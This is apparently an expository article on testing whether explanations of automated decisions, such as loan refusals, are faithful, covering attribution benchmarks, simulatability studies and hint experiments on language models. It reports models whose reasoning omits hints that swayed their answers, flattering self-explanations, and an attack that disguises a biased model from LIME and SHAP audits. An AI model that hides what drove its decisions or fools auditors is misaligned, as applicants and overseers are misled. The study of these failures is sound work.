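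The paper gives the example of a lender that uses income and debt-to-income ratio and retrains its model 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP could rank income as the main factor in about half the versions and the ratio in the others, so the reasons in a refusal letter would depend on chance. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over 25 or more models. This reduces the rate at which the top factor switches to below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied.

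This is useful to a regulator who wants to know what lenders' models generally rely on, but less useful to someone refused by one particular model. The theorem does not rule out a ranking that is faithful to that model, and an average over 25 others could hide what that model did. The theorem also concerns the importance of features across all cases, not in a single decision.

A model may react oddly to neutral values because it never saw them in training, so some researchers also remove the supposedly important features from the training data and train a new model. If its accuracy drops sharply, the features mattered. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applied this test, called ROAR, to five attribution methods on two real datasets: 45,222 census records with income as the target and 30,000 credit card accounts with default as the target. For each method, Katakam replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%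 and 50% of features with their averages, retrained a neural network each time and computed the area under the accuracy curve.

The methods scored almost the same. The areas, where lower is better, ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on the census data, with Integrated Gradients best, and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data, with LIME best. For four of the five methods, accuracy on the census data initially rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the "most important" features were removed. Katakam attributes this to the new model using correlated features as substitutes.

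That switch makes retraining the wrong test for a decision already made. If the invented lender dropped the postcode and refitted its formula, income might take over some of the postcode's weight, and the new formula might refuse the same woman. The lender would then know that it could do without the postcode, but the old formula may still have relied on it.

### Checking the explanation method

An intervention test checks one explanation. A lender that produces thousands of letters a month also needs to know whether it can trust the method behind them, and different methods often disagree. Rawal and colleagues show four explanations of a neural network's prediction that one person has diabetes. Simple gradients put family history first, while SHAP put glucose first and counted body mass index as evidence against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients counted body mass index as evidence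 for diabetes but disagreed about whether insulin or blood pressure came next. According to a review they cite, about a third of roughly 300 papers that introduced explanation methods evaluated them only by anecdote.

One check, which Katakam says Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, is to randomise the model. The tester either replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, or shuffles the outcomes among past borrowers and retrains the model on that data. Either way, the model loses what it had learned, so its explanations should change. If the lender's letters still cited income and use of credit after the tester had randomised all three weights, those reasons would have to be coming from the template.

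This check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good, because an explanation may change whenever the model does and still be wrong every time. The invented lender could also pass with a program that computes all three effects correctly but prints only the two the lender likes, as long as the printed pair varied with the weights.

In a harder test, the tester builds a model that she knows relies on a certain factor and checks whether the explanation method finds it. She could write a formula that uses only the postcode, give it applications with twenty fields and count how often the explanation names the postcode. The right answers are easy to work out for a linear formula. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that in non-linear models a feature's contribution can vary from case to case, so one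 list of true weights is not enough. It proposes measuring each feature's importance by intervention instead.

Katakam's benchmark includes three planted-cause tasks. In each, a known formula sorted 5,000 artificial cases into three classes using five or six of their 20 features. One formula was linear, one contained sines and squares, and one consisted mainly of products of two features. Katakam trained a neural network on each task, repeated everything with four random seeds, and compared the explanations with the features' true contributions in the formula. The table gives the rank correlation with those contributions, and then the share of the attribution given to features the formula did not use.

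| Method | Linear | Sines and squares | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 7% | 0.52; 24% | 0.53; 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16% | 0.51; 41% | 0.47; 50% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17% | 0.36; 62% | 0.23; 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56; 25% | 0.40; 45% | 0.43; 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52; 30% | 0.40; 46% | 0.43; 54% |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the model's output rarely varies. It scored highest on both of these measures, but no method was best on every test. On a third measure, the share of the truly important features that a method ranked at the top, LIME beat it on the linear task by 91.5% to 89.5%, and SHAP beat it on the second task by 0.1 percentage points. In the retraining test on real data, AGOP-IxG came last on the census records and third on the credit accounts. LIME's results are a warning to lenders in particular, because a method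 that does well on a linear scorecard may do badly once the lender replaces the scorecard with a more complex model.

The figures for irrelevant features may overstate the methods' errors, because Katakam compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with the network. The network got every training case right but only about 84% of new ones in the two harder tasks, so it had probably memorised some cases using irrelevant features. An explanation that reported this would be right about the network but would be scored lower for it. For a similar reason, Katakam excluded cases the network got wrong, but the problem may also affect the remaining cases. Planting the cause in the model itself gives a cleaner test of faithfulness.

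### Can the measures recognise a misleading explanation?

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, planted the cause of the decisions in the models and tested the measures used to evaluate explanations, rather than the explanation methods. Each model decided by a protected characteristic alone. One favoured men in lending, and the others favoured white people in two criminal justice datasets.

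They then disguised the models with a known attack. LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. The disguised model treats realistic records as before but uses a harmless decoy feature for artificial-looking ones. An auditor who uses LIME or SHAP therefore sees the decoy as the main cause, although the model still decides real cases by sex or race.

There were ten combinations of dataset and disguised model. For each, the researchers wrote one set of explanations that named the protected characteristic and others that named a decoy, and asked whether a measure gave the true ones a higher score. They compared three measures:

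- PGI alters the factors that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. It is a close relative of comprehensiveness.
- PGU alters the remaining factors, much as sufficiency does, and a small change is good.
- AXE alters nothing. It takes the top-ranked factors, finds the real people who are most similar on those factors alone, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision in the case at hand.

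PGI scored a decoy above the true explanation in 3 of the 10 combinations, PGU failed in 7, and AXE failed in none. In one version of the lending model, PGI gave the true explanation a score of 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.00 and 0.68.

In the loan case, AXE would probably show that the letter gives the wrong reasons. Most of the applicants closest to her in income and use of credit live outside the listed postcodes and got their loans, so the letter's two factors would predict an approval. People with ordinary finances who share only her postcode were mostly refused, because an average approved applicant would score just 30 there.

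The experiment shows that an intervention test can fail against a provider that prepares for it, especially if the test inputs look artificial. It does not show that AXE is better in general, because each model relied on a single feature, which made the correct answer unusually clear. Decoy explanations scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so a score of 0.75 means little unless it is compared with the score of a rival explanation.

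More importantly, AXE measures whether a factor *predicts* the decision, and a factor can do that without influencing the decision if it is correlated with one that does. The best safeguard is probably to combine AXE with an intervention, which means changing the factor while keeping the altered record realistic, then comparing the result with what happened to real people with similar records.

Another weakness of PGI is that a tester can define the alterations so that the measure reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly and gives that method a perfect score, as Rawal and colleagues note. A lender that uses SHAP should not grade its letters with a measure built on the same assumptions.

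### What the impossibility results rule out

Most of the theorems that seem to suggest this testing is futile concern what a reader can infer from an explanation without access to the model. They therefore leave more room for testing than the titles of their papers imply.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, starts from the principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. The theorem that follows shows how a small change in the population can expose the difference. It assumes that the explanation does about as well as the true pattern on the original population, within a margin ε, but that there is some group for which it is worse by at least δ on average. If a share λ of cases now comes from that group, and the rest from the original population, then:

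Extra error of the explanation ≥ λδ − ε

Li means closeness to the true pattern in the data, but the same arithmetic works for closeness to a model. The explanation "this lender looks only at income and use of credit" can be read as the formula without the postcode. Suppose a tenth of applicants live in listed postcodes and the explanation gives the wrong decision for 60% of them. It is then wrong for 6% of applicants overall, which a reviewer might accept. If the lender advertises in those areas and the campaign brings in a quarter of its applications, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.06, or 9%. The actual rate would be nearly 20%.

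The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that a badly explained group exists. An explanation may be exactly right about one decision and still summarize the rest poorly, so the theorem does not imply that the explanation is wrong about any given person. Li recommends giving a set of explanations, but for a single refusal, stating which cases the explanation covers may be enough.

Li also trained five kinds of model on an artificial credit score made up of four factors and found that SHAP gave different figures for each model. The top two factors were the same for all five, and the last two were in reverse order for two of them. Li takes the differences as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted. But the models themselves differ, so each set of figures could be correct for its own model.

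Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more damaging to current practice. It covers attribution methods that are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Someone looks at a feature's share and tries to infer how the model would respond to a change in that feature, for example whether a higher income would raise the score. The theorem limits how well she can do:

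Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers. Tossing a coin achieves the same trade-off between them as relying on the share assigned to each factor, because these shares also depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant, near the baseline. If the model is flexible enough, any behaviour near her can occur with any share. Income can therefore have a positive share even if earning slightly more would *lower* her score.

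The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function made of straight pieces, which neural networks can approximate or match. It is a worst-case result, but in experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients still performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods such as LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the invented formula, where all these methods give the right answer.

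It also does not apply to running the model, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate how many runs are needed for models whose output cannot change faster than their input. If a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Most of those runs are needed because the test combines ten features. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection (1 − 0.6⁵) after five runs. A yes-or-no factor such as the postcode takes two runs, one for each value.

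Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the decision. They call it informative if it rules out some way in which the model might treat other cases. Whether it does depends on what the reader knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
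|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when a closer one may exist | The depth has a known limit, or it is the closest possible |

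A counterfactual explanation might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of €3,600. She can safely conclude that €3,700 would also be enough if the model is a simple formula, but a model that could take any form might approve €3,600 and refuse €3,700. More explanations don't solve this, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave differently everywhere else. SHAP has an additional problem when two features always move together, because its values then depend partly on combinations that never occur. As a result, models that give the same output for every real person can have different SHAP values.

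Günther and colleagues require certainty, which is a high standard. Someone who sees fifty consistent explanations may reasonably expect the next case to follow the pattern, but the researchers leave such probable inference to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations are useful for finding faults in a model, and they do not call them false. In practice, a lender should add a true statement about the model's behaviour, such as "a higher income never lowers your score".

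These results don't apply to the intervention test, which shows only that the lender's system gives 38 points to this application with an unlisted postcode. That remains true however complicated the system is, but generalising from it to other applicants causes problems.

A last argument concerns evidence from records alone. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show why accurate predictions cannot certify a hidden mechanism. Let *o* stand for everything anyone has observed and *z* for the hidden attribute or mechanism. Any theory *q* about how the two are related gives a combined distribution:

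*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* given *o*)

Summing over all values of *z* gives *p*(*o*), whichever theory one started with. All the theories therefore fit the observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind would not help to choose between them. In one example, an employer's system accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and the employer takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign that the person lacks diligence. The forecasts would be just as accurate if people left because of poor working conditions.

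The argument assumes that nothing else restricts the theories, but new measurements, a suitable study design or well-founded assumptions can rule some of them out. If low incomes and listed postcodes always went together, an auditor could not tell from the lender's past decisions which of the two it used, but she could find out by running the model once with an altered postcode. An auditor with access to the model can learn which inputs it uses, although she still cannot tell from its accuracy whether a score of 26 measures the applicant's own risk of default.

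Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, similarly argue that explanations added after the fact cannot certify that a model reasons fairly about different groups, because observational data do not settle the question without causal assumptions. An auditor with access to the model can change a field for sex or ethnicity to see whether the model uses it directly. The invented formula has no such field, but its postcode list could still stand in for one. To find out whether it does, the auditor would need to know who lives in the listed areas and how the lender chose them.

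## Testing whether the explanation predicts other decisions

Someone who knows why a lender refused one applicant should be able to predict its decision on a similar one. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well a person or model given the explanation can predict the system's decisions in other cases. An intervention test compares the explanation with the system directly, but a simulatability test also depends on a reader, so an explanation can fail it by being false, incomplete or unhelpful to the reader.

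The tester starts with one decision and its explanation, finds applications that resemble the original, and runs the system on them to get its decisions. She then asks people or language models to predict those decisions. One group sees the original application, its outcome and the new applications, while another group also sees the explanation. Both groups must predict what the system will do, even when they think that decision would be wrong.

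The group without the explanation matters because many decisions are easy to guess. If readers of a letter predict 74% of decisions correctly, that is worth little if people who never saw the letter manage 73%. The difference between the groups is the *simulatability gain*:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

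Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 60% without the explanation to 74% with it, the error rate falls by 14 points out of 40, a normalised gain of 35%. This is a net figure, since an explanation can correct some predictions and spoil others. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that people did better without the explanation. The measure is unstable when the cases are easy, because if people already get 95 out of 100 right, one more correct prediction adds 20 percentage points to the gain.

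### The second loan applicant

The second applicant is the neighbour across the postcode boundary, who has the same finances as the first but scores 38 and gets the loan. Anyone who had read the first applicant's letter would expect her to be refused, because both reasons in it also apply to her. The table adds three more applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Credit in use | Postcode | Score | Decision | Prediction from the letter |
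|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | €2,400 | 35% | Unlisted | 38 | Approved | Refused |
| Third | €2,200 | 40% | Unlisted | 35 | Approved | Refused |
| Fourth | €2,200 | 40% | Listed | 23 | Refused | Refused |
| Fifth | €3,600 | 35% | Listed | 32 | Approved | Approved |

Someone using the letter would predict the right decision for two of the four applicants. Someone without it might do better, since she could notice that the first two applicants differ only in postcode and guess that it mattered. The letter gives its reader a reason to ignore the postcode, so the gain in accuracy from reading it could easily be negative.

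The fuller letter that would probably satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment is much better for predicting other decisions. It gives the pass mark and the 12 points for the postcode, and it shows that €1,200 more income, or 15 percentage points less credit in use, would each have added 6 points. A careful reader who assumes that these effects are proportional can work out all four scores.

### What the experiments found

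Most recent experiments test language models' explanations of their own answers. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, on seven datasets. The models had to say, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group or another. For each of 7,000 questions, the researchers took a similar case from the same dataset, usually a real record that differed in no more than two details. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer.

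Every model's explanations helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
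| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |

Model size had a mixed effect. The six Qwen models improved steadily with size, but the small Gemma 3 4B had the best result, and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%) did better than both the smaller and the larger Claude model. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering above a modest level of ability.

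No explanation could have corrected every prediction error, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%. The measured gain of 35.6% is a little under half of that maximum.

The averages also hide failures. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors who read them got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car go straight on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Like the lender's letter, the explanation gave a respectable principle but omitted the detail that reversed the decision.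 Across all the dilemmas, the normalised gain was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%.

Explanations helped people much less than they helped the model predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers, all students or doctoral researchers, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Each volunteer saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question whose answer they had to predict, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. With the explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%, but confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

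The volunteers' notes show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and misled them when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

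When two language models did the same task on a larger set of questions, the explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15. Most of the difference from the human result probably comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the people had to choose. On one set of follow-up questions about GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it answered more often. It guessed in 57% of cases without the explanation and 91% with it, while its accuracy when it did guess rose from 84% to 88%.

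A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared different kinds of explanation. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves. For others, a feature attribution method altered parts of the passage to find what influenced the answer, and a fixed template turned the result into a sentence. GPT-5-mini then predicted the models' answers, and a prediction counted only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

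| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

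Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of the sentence. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama 3, a random sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the one the method picked.

Some of these gains have a less flattering cause, which is that the explanations give the predictor facts about the passage. The prompts printed in the paper include both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or describes the passage helps with any question about it. In one example, the follow-up question asked for the founding date of an Office of Eastern Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini answered 1890. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With that information about the passage, and perhaps very little about the model, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the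 model would give no answer.

### Where the results agree and differ

All three studies found that explanations help prediction on average. Two of them also tested whether the help depended on which model wrote the explanation, and mostly it did not. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and across the five families the replacements kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Hong and Roth found that Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average.

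Mayne and colleagues stress the remaining difference, which was positive in every model family, and take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. They may be right, but for someone judging a letter, it matters more that a sensible account by an outsider who knew only the application and the result would produce most of the same benefit.

The studies have conflicting results on step-by-step reasoning. It was by far the best explanation in the comparison of formats, but no better than a justification written afterwards in the study with volunteers. Mayne and colleagues found it worse than the explanation in the final answer for the Qwen models. The most likely cause is that these were different kinds of text. The Qwen reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, while the reasoning in the comparison of formats averaged 31 to 36 words.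 A lender that attached pages of a model's reasoning to a letter could not rely on the most favourable result, because it came from much shorter reasoning.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in a harder setting. The researchers collected unusual behaviour and mistakes from ordinary conversations with language models, and asked five predictors whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed the behaviour. The models' own explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers then trained models on thousands of explanations that an AI agent had worked out from experiments, many of them probably incomplete or partly wrong. The trained models wrote confident, specific accounts that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the accounts were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may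 differ from the positive ones because the tasks were different. A loan application looks more like the structured records that Mayne and colleagues used, so the Mayne result is probably the better guide for lending, but it would be a poor guide for an AI system that handles free-form complaints or appeals.

### Which cases are near enough

Predictions get harder as the new case differs more from the original. When Mayne and colleagues let up to three details differ, and then up to five, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time. The drop is reasonable, since an explanation of one decision need not cover very different ones.

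If the new case is too different from the original, the test measures something other than the quality of the explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and cites their weights as the reason. The follow-up question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader would have to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, so she could understand the explanation perfectly and still predict wrongly.

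Test cases can also be too similar to the original. If each new application differs from it in only one detail, the test misses decisions that depend on two factors together, such as refusing the applicant because she both uses 60% of her credit and lives in a listed postcode.

The result also depends on how the tester writes the cases. In the study with volunteers, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up question added a relevant fact, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the question. For a lender, real applications are a sensible default because they contain combinations that occur in practice and nobody has to invent them.

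### Whether a person or a model predicts

Model predictors are cheap enough to test thousands of letters, but they are a weak substitute for people. In Hong and Roth's study, the model predictor gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would have matched about 50% of the time.

The choice of predictor model can also change the result. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the most influential sentence added 16.9 points for Llama 3, but with DeepSeek-R1 it added only 3.9. In the study of 18 models, explanations improved the two strongest predictors by about 5 points and the three weaker ones by 11 to 12. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the strong predictors were already right in almost 80% of cases. But a gap remains after normalisation, with gains of roughly 24% for the strong predictors and 34% for the weaker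 ones.

Explanations may also improve predictions by correcting a predictor's habit, even if they convey no reasons. Without an explanation, the five predictors expected the answer to change too often, and were wrong in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. With explanations, they were wrong in 12% to 20% of those cases. A predictor that became less likely to predict a change after reading any plausible text would show some of the same improvement.

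For a refusal letter, the final test should therefore use people who resemble the recipients. Before that, models can help find letters that mislead every predictor. A tester who uses models should try several, require each one to guess, and give every predictor the same facts about the case in both conditions.

### Leaks and prior knowledge

An explanation can also score well by giving away the answer. In some tests, the predictor has to guess the same decision that the explanation is about. "We refused you because your income is low" reveals that decision, whether or not income was the real reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to measure what an explanation adds beyond this leak. They did not regard leaks as a fault, since human explanations in their two datasets leaked the answer about 85% and 97% of the time.

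They counted an explanation as leaking if a predictor could name the decision from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. They then calculated the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two groups equal weight:

Adjusted gain = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, and the other 10 have no effect. The ordinary average gain is 36 points, but the adjusted gain is 20.

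Predicting *other* decisions removes most of this problem, because both groups already know the original outcome. The problem can return if the letter reveals one of the other decisions. For example, the sentence "with an unlisted postcode you would have been approved" reveals the decision on the second applicant. The sentence is true and useful, but a correct prediction about her then shows only that the reader can copy it. The tester should include cases that the letter does not explicitly settle, such as the third applicant.

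Prior knowledge is harder to remove. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a text classifier would label new texts. They chose texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them, so always predicting the correct label would score 50%. Predictors given only the task and the names of the labels scored above 70% on several datasets. These predictors evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, and explanations changed their predictions very little.

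One comparison suggests that the content of an explanation matters little. The classifier sorted people into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the label. Predictors scored 71.2% on average with either explanation.

Researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the names rewards explanations that leak them. They added a dummy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which number, and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden labels, along with several predictors and extra cases that the system gets wrong.

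Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, selected related questions more strictly. They kept only those on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so the predictor's own knowledge would mislead it. They then trained models to write reasoning that helped the predictor. The training raised accuracy on these questions by only about 2 points, but it improved detection of the influence of hints planted in the prompt by 35 points, so good results in a narrow test may not carry over to a broader one.

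In lending, the most useful cases are those where common sense gives the wrong answer. Most people will predict that a lender refuses someone with a low income and large debts, whether or not they have read a letter. Fewer would predict that the third applicant gets a loan despite having worse finances than the first, or that the lender refuses someone in a listed postcode who scores 30 and has the same income and credit use as the average approved applicant.

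### Passing with a reason missing

If people who have read an explanation predict decisions in similar cases better than people who haven't, they have learned something useful about the system. This is valuable to an applicant who wants to know what to change. Even the lender's current letter would help someone predict that the fifth applicant, with an income of €3,600, gets the loan.

The letter may still omit an important reason, because an omitted factor lowers the score only if it varies among the test cases. Suppose the letter leads to the right prediction for every applicant in a listed postcode and the wrong one for everybody else, as in the table, and that people without the letter are right 60% of the time. If a tenth of the test cases have unlisted postcodes, readers of the letter score 90%, a normalised gain of 75%. If half of them do, readers score 50%, and the normalised gain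 is −25%. The lender could get the higher figure without cheating, simply by taking the cases from a branch in a listed area.

A strong correlation between postcode and income can have the same effect, because someone might then correctly predict almost every decision from a letter that mentioned only income.

A tester can guard against both problems by reporting accuracy separately for each factor that differs from the original case. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they looked for which details, when changed, most often went with highly misleading explanations. In the income task these were education and occupation, while changes in race, sex and age made no noticeable difference. In the loan case, this breakdown would show that readers of the letter are wrong whenever an applicant differs from the first only in having an unlisted postcode. To produce it, the tester needs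 a full list of the system's inputs and enough cases in which each input the explanation doesn't mention changes. If the records contain no suitable pair, the tester needs to create one by altering an application.

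## Testing what a language model says about its own decision

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, decides whether to approve it and drafts the letter. The model refuses the same applicant and writes that her modest income and her use of credit made repayment uncertain. The lender no longer has a list of factors and weights to compare with the letter, but it can still test the model on altered applications.

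This letter is a self-explanation, because the system that made the decision also wrote the letter. The model writes it as it writes any other text, one piece at a time, from the application and whatever it has written so far. Nothing in that process makes the letter match the computation that led to the refusal. People may still expect it to be better informed than an account from a separate program.

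Training probably makes such letters more convincing than they should be. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and raters can judge how an explanation reads but cannot see what produced the decision. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that this kind of training teaches models to agree with users whether or not they are right. That research was about agreement, but the same ratings would also reward explanations that people like.

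Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked whether models behaved consistently with their own explanations. The results varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so they concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

Many models write out their reasoning, called *chain-of-thought*, before they answer. This text can affect the decision because it becomes part of the model's input for the rest of the response. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning may leave out other information the model used, even when the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer.

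### The paired-input test

Testers usually look for such omissions by extending an intervention test. They copy an application and change one detail that might influence the decision, such as a name, a postcode or a note in the file that hints at the expected answer. They run both versions and compare the decisions, then read both explanations to see whether either gives the changed detail as a reason.

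| | An account gives the detail as a reason | Neither account does |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changed | Consistent with a true account | Unmentioned influence |
| The decision stayed the same | The reason was not decisive, and may be invented | No problem found |

An account may mention a detail without giving it as a reason, as in "the applicant, who lives in a listed postcode, has a modest income", so searching for the word "postcode" doesn't show whether the account gives it as a reason. A language model may also decide the same application differently on different runs. The tester therefore has to run each version several times, or run many pairs and count the changes in each direction.

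Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Mehta describes the work, they added features to prompts, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. The suggestions shifted the models' answers significantly, but the step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave similar hints to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, and again found that the reasoning left out hints that had determined the answer.

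The test suits commercial language models because it needs only inputs and outputs. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that many older checks need access to a model's internals, which is nearly impossible with language models because of their size and their owners' secrecy.

### Do models report an influence when asked?

Mehta ran the largest of these hint experiments in December 2025, with 11 models and 5,788 trials in the main part. Each trial was a multiple-choice question with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like a technical tag that marked the answer as verified, while others were statements that a user who was usually right believed that answer.

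| Instruction to the model | Trials | Response acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that someone is monitoring the reasoning | 1,911 | 21.8% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% |

The default rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, although the Qwen model completed only 57 trials. Mehta then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In the step-by-step condition, the models confirmed in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that models can report what influenced them but do not do so by default.

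The figures support a weaker conclusion because the 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one printed example, a tag marked the wrong meaning of "GDP" as verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right meaning without mentioning the tag. Since the tag did not determine the answer, leaving it out does not make the explanation unfaithful.

Models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 of the 5,788 trials, and in 382 of those they did not acknowledge the hint. All 382 must have come from the first two conditions, because every response in the third acknowledged the hint. Models therefore followed a hint silently in at most 10% of the trials without the order to report. Some of these cases were probably ordinary mistakes. Models also chose one of the two other wrong answers 1,075 times, so if mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong answers, models would have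 picked the hinted one about 540 times without the hint's influence. The main experiment did not test the same questions without hints, so it cannot show how often the hint changed the answer.

The follow-up question does not settle whether the models had the ability either. The original question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by rereading it. A model could also know that it saw a hint without knowing that the hint changed its answer, and an applicant needs to know what changed the decision. Of the 382 silent cases, Mehta classifies 317 as denials in the follow-up and only 65 as admissions. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4%, which allows only 12 denials in the whole step-by-step condition. The models may have confirmed seeing the hint but denied that it influenced them. Some of those denials could be true, but the breakdown gives little reason to think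 that models report influences accurately when asked.

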